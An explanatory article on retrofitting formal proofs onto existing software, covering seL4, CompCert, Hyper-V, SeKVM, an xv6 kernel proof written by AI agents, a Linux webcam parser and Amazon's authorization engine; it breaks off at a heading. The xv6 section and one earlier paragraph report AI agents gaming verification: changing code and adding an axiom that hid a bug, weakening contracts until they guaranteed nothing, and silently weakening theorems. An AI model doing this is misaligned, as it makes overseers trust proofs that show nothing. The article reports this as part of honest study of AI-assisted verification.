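# Retrofitting formal guarantees onto systems that were never designed to be verified

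## What a formal guarantee is and why most systems lack one

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what it should. A test checks the program's result for one input, while a proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a fair number of smaller programs, but nearly all the software in use was developed without a proof or the precise description of correct behaviour that a proof needs. Retrofitting means adding a guarantee afterwards, by proving something about the existing code, replacing or rewriting parts of it, or isolating the parts whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. Researchers are now trying similar methods on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code.

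### A function that copies bytes

A small function is enough to show what goes into such a guarantee. This C function copies n bytes from one place in memory (src) to another (dst).

```c
void copy(char *dst, const char *src, size_t n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
}
```

Its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, has two parts. The precondition, which must hold before the call, is that src points to n bytes that the program may read, dst points to n bytes that it may write, and the two regions do not overlap. The postcondition, which must hold afterwards, is that dst[k] equals the original value of src[k] for every k from 0 to n − 1, and that no byte outside the destination has changed. Without that last condition, a function that copied correctly and then erased the rest of memory would meet the specification. Logicians write the whole claim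 as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards.

The proof goes by induction on the number of bytes copied. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after each iteration. Here the invariant is that i is at most n, the first i bytes of the destination match the source, and everything else is unchanged. This holds trivially when i is 0. If it holds for i and the loop copies one more byte, it holds for i + 1. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the invariant is now the postcondition. Most of the effort goes into proving the step from i to i + 1. F*'s *Example*, a worked memcpy in a language made for such proofs, has a separate lemma for this step: if two sequences agree on their first i elements and on the next one, they agree on their first i + 1.

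For the function above, that step fails. The counter i is an int, which on most machines holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647, while n is a size_t, which on a 64-bit machine can be far larger. The proof therefore needs i + 1 to fit in an int, which the precondition does not guarantee. If a caller asks for three billion bytes, the counter overflows, and the C standard leaves the result undefined. On typical hardware the counter wraps round to a negative number, the comparison with n converts that to a very large positive one, and the loop ends some 850 million bytes early without an error. Tests on buffers of ordinary size never reach the overflow. The mistake is easy to make, and *On memcpy* (2011), a post from the makers of the C analysis tool Frama-C, gives a typical implementation with the same mismatch of types.

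A programmer can complete the proof either by declaring i as a size_t or by leaving the code alone and adding n ≤ 2,147,483,647 to the precondition. Narrowing the precondition, a constant temptation with old code, doesn't fix the bug. Every caller must then keep n within the limit, and if the callers have no proofs of their own, nobody checks that they do.

An automatic solver can handle most of the proof for a function this small. For larger programs, people write the proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks it mechanically. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in Rocq. The user states a goal and applies tactics, which are commands that either break a goal into smaller ones or prove it. Rocq then assembles a complete proof object, and a small trusted kernel checks it. Because the kernel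 checks the proof, it does not matter who or what found it.

The guarantee still depends on some components being correct, and together these make up the trusted base. For the copying function, they include the proof assistant's kernel, the formal model of C, the compiler, the processor, and any unverified code that can write to the same memory. The model of C deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It is tempting to simplify the model by treating an int as an unbounded whole number, but the proof would then succeed even though the code still contained the bug.

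To verify a whole system, a team usually writes an abstract description of it and proves refinement, meaning that every behaviour of the concrete program is one the abstract description allows. The abstract version of the copying function is a single step, after which the destination holds what the source held. A loop that moves one byte at a time refines that step, as does a faster loop that moves eight. To prove refinement, the team picks a relation between abstract and concrete states, and shows that whenever the concrete program takes a step from a related pair of states, some abstract step leads to a related pair again. The abstract description may leave choices open. In *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), the abstract description of an operating-system kernel lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread or the idle one. The next level down fixes a round-robin order by priority,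 and the C code implements that order with queues.

### The ladder of guarantees

Guarantees come in different strengths. The right-hand column applies each one to the copying function.

| Guarantee | What it rules out | For the copying function |
|---|---|---|
| Type safety | Using a value as a kind of thing it is not, such as an error code as a pointer | Source and destination hold the same type of element |
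| Memory safety | Reading or writing memory that the program should not | The loop stays inside both buffers |
| Absence of run-time errors | Bad memory accesses, and also overflow, division by zero and the like | The counter never overflows |
| Functional correctness | Any departure from the specification | All n bytes arrive and nothing else changes |
| Security properties | Breaches of a policy on who may read, change or block what | One program's bytes reach another only where the policy permits |

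The lower rungs are appealing mostly because they need little specification from the user, since "never overflow" means the same thing for every program. Li, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *An Incremental Path Towards a Safer OS Kernel*, estimated how many vulnerabilities each rung could prevent by sorting 1,475 published Linux vulnerabilities. Type safety together with ownership safety (memory safety extended to concurrent access) could have prevented roughly 42% of them, and functional correctness a further 35%. The remaining 23% came from weak access rules, numeric errors such as overflow, and various other causes. The sorting relied on each vulnerability's category label, not on attempted proofs. The 35% is probably too high, because a correctness proof rules out only the bugs its specification covers.

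Industry mostly proves less than full functional correctness. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, by Dross, Foliard and colleagues, describes practice at Altran UK, a firm that uses SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with a prover attached. Altran aims by default to prove the absence of run-time errors. It considers proving full functional correctness only for software at the highest integrity levels, and not always then, even though its programmers wrote the code with proof in mind. Most retrofits also aim for less than full functional correctness, because nobody wrote down what the old code was supposed to do.

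Security properties are at the top because a program can match its specification exactly while the specification permits a leak. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe a subtle case in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They proved integrity, meaning no unauthorised changes to data, about seL4's abstract specification in 7.4 person-months, and refinement extended the result to the code with no extra effort. Confidentiality did not carry over in the same way, because where the specification lets the scheduler pick any thread, an implementation could pick according to a secret, and an observer could then infer the secret from the choice. The team spent 18.5 person-months making the specification deterministic and updating the existing proofs, and another 20.4 on the confidentiality proofs themselves.

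### Two systems designed for proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware while device drivers and most services run outside it. In the 2009 paper it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. The proof comes to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, counting libraries and generated proofs. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself.

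The team designed the kernel to make the proof easier. They wrote a prototype in a subset of Haskell that translates automatically into Isabelle, then rewrote it by hand in C. In the C code, they avoided goto, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly off and polls for them at a few chosen points, so the proof does not have to consider an interruption between any two instructions. The C code still had defects. Student projects and a port to another processor revealed 16 before the main work on the C proof began, and the proof revealed another 144.

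The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel did not cover the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management or hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C as verified. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the kernel's machine code against the C.

CompCert is a compiler from a large subset of C to assembly code for the PowerPC processor. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives its central theorem in one line:

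For all S, C and B ∉ Wrong: if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

S is the source program and C is the compiled program. S ⇓ B means that S runs with observable behaviour B, which consists of its input and output and whether it terminates. Wrong is the set of behaviours in which a program does something undefined, such as reading outside an array. So if the source program never goes wrong, the compiled program behaves exactly as the source prescribes, including any bugs. If the source goes wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem.

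The original development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. Of those lines, 14% are the compiler's algorithms, 10% define what the various languages mean, and 76% are proof. Leroy split compilation into 14 passes using 8 intermediate languages, so that each pass was small enough to prove separately. He lists what users must still trust: the formal definitions of C and PowerPC assembly, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn Coq code into an executable, and Coq itself. He thought the language definitions were perhaps the most delicate of these.

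Later papers give other figures for both projects, partly because they count different things. For seL4, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, give about 20 person-years, and Tu and colleagues give 22. Klein and colleagues (2014) reported 20.5 person-years for the correctness proof and 2.2 for the kernel, a total of 22.7. Trustworthy Systems puts the whole project, from design to verification, at about 25. CompCert's figures rose as the project grew, from 50,000 lines and 4 person-years in Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) to 100,000 lines and 6 person-years in Tu and colleagues' paper.

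All of these take human labour, but AI is reducing the amount that proofs require. A system built by He and colleagues, which combines a language model with Isabelle's own search tools, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof for one pass of another verified compiler in about four days, whereas its author had spent several months on a comparable proof by hand. In both cases, though, people had already decided what to prove, and the agent had the earlier proof to imitate. The paper also warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. As proofs require less human work, most of the remaining effort goes into the specification, which is where older systems are weakest.

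### What older systems lack

Linux, by contrast, has tens of millions of lines of code, and Li and colleagues report that developers add more than 1.5 million a year. Verifying the yearly additions alone at the rate of the seL4-specific proof, 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, would occupy about 1,900 people full time. This estimate is crude and, for human labour, probably too low, because length is not the main difficulty.

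The rules for using one part of Linux from another are often unwritten or vague. Li and colleagues give the example of the field that holds a file's size. According to a comment in the source, a certain lock may or may not protect this field, and only some of the calling functions already hold that lock. The record for a disk block has 16 flags, and it is complicated to work out which of the 65,536 possible combinations are valid. Someone would have to decide what the rules are before anyone could write a precondition for a function that uses this record.

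Shared state makes verification even harder. A proof of an invariant about a data structure has to cover every function that could break the invariant, including functions whose purpose is unrelated to that structure. This can take a lot of work even in a small, tidy kernel. The seL4 team made one late change, adding single-use tokens for replying to messages, that touched less than 5% of the code. Re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. In Linux, references to the state of TCP connections appear throughout the general networking code, so it is hard to say how much of that code a proof about TCP would have to cover.

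### Transformers

Linux does at least have function names, comments and some boundaries between modules. A neural network has none of these.

Most current language models are transformers. The input to a transformer is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. In between comes arithmetic with a large set of fixed numbers, the weights, of which a big model has many billions. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and every one of these components reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. Leaving aside some rescaling, a common form of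 layer changes the vector x at one position like this:

x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a score for the current token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes vectors derived from those tokens in those proportions. The proportions make up the head's attention pattern. A head that always puts all its weight on the previous token is in effect a copying function. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into scores for the possible next tokens, which determine their probabilities.

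Training sets a language model's weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts all of them to make the actual next token in a large body of text more probable. Later training adjusts them towards other goals, such as following instructions.

The result is a definite program that anyone with the weights can run, and every multiplication in it has an exact meaning. But there is no source code in which somebody named the parts and recorded their purposes, and nobody wrote a precondition for any attention head. Every component can also read what all the earlier ones added to the residual stream, so the stream is a global variable of the kind that makes kernel proofs laborious.

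Researchers have begun to replace pieces of trained networks with short programs that people can read and check. Software engineers have spent decades getting partial guarantees for code that wasn't designed to be verified. Each guarantee is defined by the property proved, the object it was proved about, the inputs it covers, and what the proof leaves out. How many of their methods still work when the unverified part is a set of weights?

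## Proving existing code correct without rewriting it

The most direct retrofit leaves the program as it is and proves it correct. Verifiers first need a formal model of the programming language or processor. They then work out a contract for each function, consisting of the precondition and postcondition that the original programmers never wrote down, and find the invariants of the data that functions share. When a proof fails, either the code has a bug or a contract or invariant is wrong, and the mistake has to be corrected before they try again. Whenever the program changes afterwards, somebody has to repair the proof.

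### Working out what a function expects

Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, runs several operating systems on one computer, each in its own virtual machine. It had about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembler, and its programmers did not have verification in mind. From 2007 to 2010, researchers from Microsoft and several German institutions tried to verify it anyway. *VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009) describes the tool they built. Programmers write contracts and invariants as annotations in the C code, and VCC checks each function separately with an automatic solver, using only the contracts of the functions it calls. A preprocessor removes the annotations before the ordinary compiler runs.

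A simplified example from their paper shows where a contract comes from. Hyper-V keeps a record for each virtual machine, with a field for its lifecycle stage and a flag that marks it as signalled. The record has an invariant that only an active machine may have the flag set. A short function sets the flag without checking anything, so calling it on a machine that is shutting down would break the invariant. The function therefore needs the precondition that the machine is active.

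Whether that precondition is reasonable depends on the callers. The caller in the example looks the machine up in a table and calls the function only after checking that the machine exists and is active, so it meets the precondition. In general, a precondition must be strong enough for the function's body to be correct, but no stronger than every caller can satisfy. If a caller can't guarantee what the body needs, either the program has a bug or the invariant is wrong. The real record has 98 fields, so there is a lot of this work to do.

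### How far the Hyper-V project got

*Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification*, by Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz, reports that the team had verified "crucial and tricky portions" of Hyper-V when the project ended in 2010. A later paper by other researchers puts the share at 20% of the code. The larger gap was that nobody had an overall argument, even on paper, connecting the verified functions to the machine they ran on and showing that the hypervisor as a whole was correct.

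VCC assumed that all processor cores see writes to memory in one agreed order. Real x64 processors hold writes back in buffers, so one core can briefly see an old value that another has already replaced. VCC also assumed, as C programs do, that a working stack and memory map already existed. But Hyper-V's own C code sets those up, so the proof risked being circular. The processor manufacturers' manuals left out details of how the processor reads its page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones. Manufacturers shared those details only with their most important customers, under nondisclosure agreements. The team wrote a 300-page formal model of the processor, covering 140 instructions.

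Cohen and colleagues report that researchers worked out much of the missing theory in the two years after the project ended. The functions that VCC had checked did meet their contracts, but only on a machine that behaved as VCC assumed.

### Shrinking the problem first

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is harder to verify than Hyper-V because, together with Linux, it has more than two million lines of code. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) avoided verifying most of it. They split KVM into a small core, which runs at a higher privilege level and controls all access to virtual machines' data, and an untrusted part containing everything else, including the Linux kernel. They proved that in their version, SeKVM, neither the untrusted part nor other virtual machines can read or alter a virtual machine's private data, whatever they do.

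The core has 3,800 lines, not counting a cryptography library that others had already verified. The split took one person-year and changed about 1,500 lines of existing KVM code. The proof took two more person-years and 32,700 lines of Coq. On most realistic workloads, the modified KVM ran less than 10% slower than bare hardware, about the same slowdown as ordinary KVM.

The SeKVM proof is only partly about existing code. About 500 of the core's 3,800 lines came from KVM, and the team wrote the rest. The old code still performs most of the hypervisor's functions, but the theorem covers only confidentiality and integrity, so a faulty Linux could still prevent a virtual machine from running. The team did not connect its proofs about C to its proofs about assembly code, which would have required a verified compiler for multiprocessor Arm code, and none existed. They also excluded side-channel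 attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing.

The confidentiality proof needed a new technique because an ordinary refinement proof can miss a leak when code runs on several cores. Suppose a function takes a lock, points an entry in one machine's page table at a page belonging to another, corrects the entry, and releases the lock. The table is correct when the lock is released, so the function would pass a proof that treats the locked section as a single step. But the processor reads page tables without taking the lock, so a second core could use the wrong entry before it is corrected and read the other machine's data. Li and colleagues therefore require the specification to record every intermediate write that another core could see. They list five bugs that they found during the confidentiality and integrity proofs but had not found by checking the code against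 its specification.

### A whole kernel, down to its machine code

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that students modify in their coursework. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions. It has processes, pipes and a file system that survives power cuts, and it runs on several cores with interrupts switched on. Nobody designed it for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved the whole kernel correct in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs.

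The main theorem restricts what the console may print. If the user types `echo hello world`, the console may print only `hello world` or one of a listed set of errors, such as a message that echo failed to start. The theorem covers echo, cat, grep and a few more commands, including combinations that use pipes or write to files, and it holds over any number of power cuts. If the user types something outside that list, such as a command that overwrites the shell, the theorem no longer restricts the console, but the kernel still maintains all its invariants.

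This is a safety property, so it rules out wrong outputs without requiring any right ones. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, and the evidence that xv6 does print comes from running it. The proof does not establish liveness, the property that every process eventually makes progress. It does not cover information flow either, so one process might still learn another's data. The kernel can also halt deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as slots for open files' records.

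#### The machine and the contracts

The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it requires trust in a model of the computer but not in the compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took the official formal model of a RISC-V processor core, in which they found and fixed an error, and added their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures. To check the result, they compared its behaviour with that of an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor on 77 small test programs, and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their model's disk carried out requests strictly in order, while the emulator's could reorder them, so they changed the model and repaired the affected proofs. The final model still allows less reordering of memory accesses than the RISC-V standard does, so the theorem does not cover every RISC-V chip.

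To handle several cores at once, they used concurrent separation logic, in which each part of the proof owns certain registers and memory locations that no other part may touch. For example, a function might acquire a lock, add one to a shared counter and release the lock. While the lock is free, an invariant attached to it owns the counter. Acquiring the lock transfers ownership to the function, which can then load, increment and store the counter as if no other core existed. Releasing the lock transfers ownership back. To write contracts like this, somebody has to decide which lock protects which data, a rule that programmers often leave unwritten. They found one kernel bug when a proof got stuck because the code was writing to a field while holding the wrong lock.

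The usual triple {P} C {Q} doesn't fit a bare processor, which never finishes and which an interrupt can divert at any instruction. The contracts have this form instead:

P −∗ (Q −∗ safe) −∗ safe

The symbol −∗ is separation logic's version of "implies". "Safe" means the machine can keep running from its current state without breaking an invariant or doing anything undefined. P describes the state when the call begins, and Q the state when the function returns. The caller must prove the part in brackets, that it is safe to continue after the return. Given that and P, the function's proof shows that it is safe to start running the function.

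Each function's proof assumes the contracts of the functions it calls. Separate files then link the proofs together, up to the first instruction the processor executes at power-on. If two proofs use incompatible contracts for the same function, the link fails. The intermediate contracts therefore need little auditing, and a sceptical reader can concentrate on the statement of the final theorem. Checking that statement still means reading 4,627 lines of definitions, about 70% of the length of the kernel's source, plus the official processor model.

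#### The size of the proof

| | seL4 | SeKVM's core | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 3,800 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 32,700 | 1.6 million |
| Proof lines per line of code | 23 | 9 | 240 |
| Human time on the proof | about 20 person-years | 2 person-years | 102 days, two people |

The xv6 ratio is about ten times seL4's, but the totals count different things. The 1.6 million lines include about 330,000 generated by tools and about 260,000 on the user programs and the console theorem. About 725,000 lines are specifically about the kernel, or 109 per line of source, which is still nearly five times seL4's ratio. Some of the difference comes from working with individual machine instructions on eight cores, whereas seL4's original proof dealt with C on one core with interrupts mostly off.

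Agents also write longer proofs than people do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich let them spell out steps that a human would leave to an automatic search, because the longer version is faster to check. When an agent later ported the whole development from Rocq to Lean, the proof shrank by about half. Length is a passable measure of effort for proofs that people write, but not for these agent-written ones.

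Verifying xv6 took far less human time than verifying seL4, even though the 102 days spent on xv6 include building the framework. But the seL4 team proved that seL4 does everything its specification says, and later added a confidentiality proof, which xv6 lacks.

### What the agents did and what the people did

The agents were sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They wrote every line that wasn't generated by a tool, roughly 1.27 million in total. The two authors typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words. Most were requests for tasks such as finishing the proof of one named function. Claude ran for a total of 2,153 hours, often in several sessions at once. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers. About 9% of the session records no longer exist, so the counts of prompts and hours are somewhat low.

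The researchers laid out the overall plan, chose the abstractions and worked out ownership at each moment. Agents were bad at this. In specifying the file system, they described every function in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish. The proofs went through after the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer, so the researchers threw the work away and started again with a more exact goal. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each.

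Some of the failures were harder to notice. One agent, asked to verify a function that allocates file records, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug. Early in the project, agents altered contracts to make the proofs easier, sometimes until the contracts guaranteed nothing. This happened less after the authors put contracts and proofs in separate files, so that agents could tell which files to leave alone. Near the end, the authors learned that their theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed that every reboot started with a fresh disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document that neither author had read in full. Rocq could not have caught the mistake, since the theorem's proof was valid.

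When a tool infers contracts from code, a bug can end up in the contract. In xv6, a request to kill process number 0 marked an unused slot in the process table, so some future process would die as soon as it started. The bug broke no invariant and came to light only because the specification for this behaviour would have been so odd. A tool that derived contracts from the code might well have recorded the behaviour as correct.

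Call sites give some protection, since they show what the rest of the program relies on. In one case the proof showed that a check on the number of arguments was redundant, because the caller had already made it. The check was also off by one in the unsafe direction, and it was deleted. But call sites show only the behaviour that callers rely on, and nothing in xv6 relied on the odd behaviour of process 0 or on its absence.

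Other researchers have started using agents to infer specifications. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues describe agents that do this while translating unverified code into a formal language, though they call their account anecdotal. For xv6, the final theorem revealed contracts that were too weak to support it, but it could not reveal a contract that accurately described what the code did but not what anyone wanted it to do.

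Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had an advantage that most people verifying old code would lack. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, so someone writing the prompts knew its unwritten rules. They also changed the kernel where they had to. Besides fixing 11 bugs, ten in the kernel and one in grep, they removed a debugging feature for students, changed how the kernel prints messages and made it check for reused process numbers. They added a small sandbox for untrusted programs too, to show that they could prove it worked.

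### What the seL4 benchmark leaves out

On their seL4 benchmark, He and colleagues automatically proved 77.6% of the theorems, but this result measures a narrower skill. Their system uses a small language model, trained on steps from existing proofs, to generate the next step, then runs that step in Isabelle. It discards any resulting goal for which Isabelle's tools find a counterexample and continues from the most promising of the others. An earlier model had proved 88 of the 1,077 theorems in the same benchmark's test set. In a trial where experts worked with the new system, it cut their proof-writing effort by about 80%.

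Every theorem in the benchmark comes with its statement and the libraries it needs. One example is the theorem that if the kernel has no dangling pointers, it will still have none after swapping two capabilities (tokens that grant access to something). The human proof has three steps and relies on an existing lemma about writing a single capability. Somebody has already done work here that old code still needs. They decided that this invariant matters, found a form of it that every kernel operation preserves, split the argument into pieces small enough to prove, and fixed the bugs, so all the statements are true.

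The percentage also makes the system look better than it is, because a proof about a whole kernel needs every one of its lemmas, and a gap in one can leave the final theorem unproved. The xv6 agents did close every gap, but two experts redirected them whenever they got lost.

### Keeping the proof alive

The xv6 proof should be even more fragile than seL4's, where one small change took a person-year of work, because it applies to one particular compiled file. Adding a line of C can move most of the kernel's functions to new addresses, which breaks every proof that mentions an address. Kaashoek and Zeldovich think human proof engineers would be unlikely to tolerate this.

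The proof was moved 26 times to a new version of xv6, and timings are available for 25 of those updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Together, the updates took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the project's agent time. The median update changed 2,822 lines of specifications and proofs that agents had written, and many lines that tools regenerated. Most of the repairs were mechanical, and the agents wrote scripts to reduce the work in later ones.

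Changes to what the code means take longer. The slowest update took 12.2 hours because, besides the shifted addresses, the C code had gained a check that required a change to a contract. One update to the processor model took 10.9 hours because it affected the proofs about page tables. Strengthening a contract that many functions depend on was slow throughout the project. Each round took about an hour and involved attempting a proof, finding a contract too weak, and revising it and everything that used it. Agents were much better at writing new proofs than at revising old ones, and even simple reorganisations needed careful supervision. These figures come from a small kernel whose maintainers were willing to wait for the proof. The Hyper-V team had hoped that ordinary developers would eventually maintain the annotations along with the code, which would be much harder.

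SeKVM's design avoids most of this work. Its theorem holds for any behaviour of the untrusted part, so Linux developers can rewrite that part without invalidating the proof. Only changes to the 3,800-line core, or to the hardware it relies on, require new proofs.

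## Replacing one component with a verified equivalent

Verifying old code as it stands means working with its language, shared state and unwritten rules. An alternative is to replace one component with a new version that is easier to verify. The rest of the system stays unverified and should work as before.

The team first chooses a part with a narrow interface, meaning that the rest of the program calls it through a few functions and doesn't depend on its internals. They extract this part so that it runs alone, and write a replacement with the same interface. They then run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which is called differential testing. Finally, they prove that the replacement has the property they care about and swap it in.

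The comparison gives evidence that the new component behaves like the old one, but only on the inputs tested. The proof isn't limited to those inputs, but it relates the new component to a specification and may not mention the old one. Most of the difficulties with this method arise because the new component can meet its specification and still differ from the old one on an untested input.

### A parser in Linux's webcam driver

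A webcam sends the computer a block of bytes, called a descriptor, that lists the video formats and frame sizes it supports. Linux's USB Video Class (UVC) driver parses the descriptor, which a malicious device can fill with any bytes. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the verification company Runtime Verification rewrote this parser in safe Rust. Safe Rust prevents memory errors through compile-time and run-time checks. If a run-time check fails, the program panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way.

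The team chose this parser because it had had two vulnerabilities of the same class, sixteen years apart. The first, in 2008, was a buffer overflow. The second, CVE-2024-53104, was probably part of the phone-unlocking exploit described in Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025). The parser goes through the descriptor twice, first counting the frame types to decide how much memory to allocate, then filling that memory. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-53104*, the first pass did not count frames of an undefined type, but the second pass parsed them and wrote past the end of the buffer.

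#### Extracting and comparing

The team copied the parsing code out of the kernel byte for byte and wrote stand-ins only for the kernel functions around it. They kept the counting pass and the exact-size allocation. If they had given the parser a large buffer instead, the 2024 bug could not have occurred in the extracted version, and proving its absence there would have shown nothing about the kernel.

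A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs, then fed the same bytes to the C and Rust versions and compared the results field by field. After the team fixed a porting mistake, it found no divergences in 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the code's edges (the possible jumps from one block of instructions to another). This is decent evidence of equivalence but far from a proof, because the other 7% of edges went untested and edge coverage records only which jumps a program took, not the values it was handling.

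One divergence came from the compiler. The parser calculates the size of a frame buffer as

size = bits per pixel × width × height ÷ 8

using 32-bit signed arithmetic. As with the counter in the copying function, C leaves an overflow here undefined, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. Linux's developers compile the kernel with a flag, `-fno-strict-overflow`, that makes the number wrap round instead. The team had compiled the extracted C without this flag, so the compiler optimised it differently. When they added the flag, the divergence disappeared. The Rust therefore matches the C as Linux compiles it, and might not match the same source code compiled in another way.

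The two versions now agreed on a wrong value. For a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits per pixel, the product is 2³², which wraps to zero, so the driver records a buffer size of zero for a frame that needs 512 megabytes. The team traced where the driver uses this number and found no way to corrupt memory with it, because every copying routine takes its limit from the memory actually allocated. But a size of zero makes a later setup step fail, which can crash a kernel configured to treat warnings as fatal. Someone else had reported the problem ten days earlier with a better fix, so the team withdrew its own patch. While reviewing the other patch, they found one way the size could still be zero and submitted three further patches.

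#### What the team proved

The team used Charon and Aeneas to translate the Rust parser into Lean functions. They proved that on any input, the parser either returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever, and never has undefined behavior. Safe Rust already guarantees most of this. The harder theorem is that the parser never panics on well-formed input. They proved the part of it that corresponds to the 2024 bug, that the counting pass never counts fewer items than the parsing pass writes. In August 2026 the full proof still lacked an invariant linking the parser's position in the bytes to the structure of the descriptor. The team had reduced this gap to four lemmas.

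The team's first version of the counting lemma was false, though it looked obviously true. Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, found a counterexample in which a running total with no upper limit overflowed. The team then added limits to the lemma's assumptions. The narrower precondition is harmless here because any input that passes the parser's validity checks already falls within the limits.

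The size of the frame buffer appears in neither theorem, so even the finished proof would not have ruled out the wrong value. The team also did not complete the last step of the method, since they sent Linux a set of patches rather than the Rust parser.

### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon Web Services has replaced its authorization engine, which runs more than a billion times a second, with a formally verified equivalent. The engine checks each request against the policies customers write about who may do what with their data. After about a decade of use, the old engine's maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not disrupt anyone. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the replacement, which took four years.

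The developers first considered verifying the existing Java code, but the available tools handled its exceptions and mutable state poorly. So they wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and compiled it to Java.

#### Recovering the specification

The old engine had public documentation but no formal specification, so the team reconstructed one from the documentation and the code. They made it executable so they could test it against the old engine. Random inputs were of little use because the engine immediately denies almost any random request. The team instead wrote generators that produced policies and requests likely to match, and after about three person-months they had found and corrected 13 differences. They also proved 52 lemmas that should hold if the specification was correct. One of these is the documented rule that an explicit denial in any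 policy overrides every permission.

The specification can be slow as long as it is clear. Policies may contain patterns such as `photo-*.jpg`, where the star stands for any run of characters. When it reaches a star, the specification tries dropping the star from the pattern, in case it matches nothing more, and tries dropping the next character from the text, in case the star matches it. This is easy to check by eye, but in the worst case it takes exponential time. The real implementation uses a loop whose running time grows only with the square of the input length. The team proved that the loop gives the same answer as the specification for every pattern and text. That function takes up 220 lines, half of them annotations for the prover.

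The proof covers only the Dafny code. The team wrote their own compiler to translate that code into Java that the old engine's operators could read and review. They did not verify this compiler, but they tested its output against that of Dafny's standard compiler on random programs and fixed several bugs. They also had to trust about 1,500 lines describing how Java's standard library behaves.

#### Running both engines on live requests

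In 2023 the team ran the new engine as a shadow, evaluating real requests alongside the old engine without affecting the outcome. They began with 0.1% of requests and worked up to all of them. This exposed seven mismatches, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. The proofs were still valid, but the specification they relied on didn't exactly describe the old engine's behavior.

One mismatch arose because the team had deliberately dropped milliseconds from dates and times, reasoning that a policy change can take seconds to spread through a global system anyway. Suppose a policy allows access before 12:00:00.5 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.2. The old engine would allow the request, but the new one would cut both times to 12:00:00 and refuse it, because the request time would no longer be earlier than the cutoff. Other mismatches involved unusual wildcard patterns and the representation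 of Unicode text. In every case, the team changed the new engine to match the old one.

The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second. Amazon switched over in early 2024 and kept the old engine running as the shadow for another month. It found no differences and turned the old engine off.

The new engine is about three times as fast as the old one, and average response time across services fell by 65%. Part of the speedup came from rewriting the code. The proof also made it safer to optimise, because the team could prove that each faster version still met the same specification, and no optimisation caused a mismatch.

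Keeping the proofs working took a lot of work. At one stage, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, sometimes delaying deployment by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs more robust by spelling out steps they had left to the automatic solver. This increased the proofs in the text-handling module from 300 lines to 1,100.

### Old behaviour as the specification

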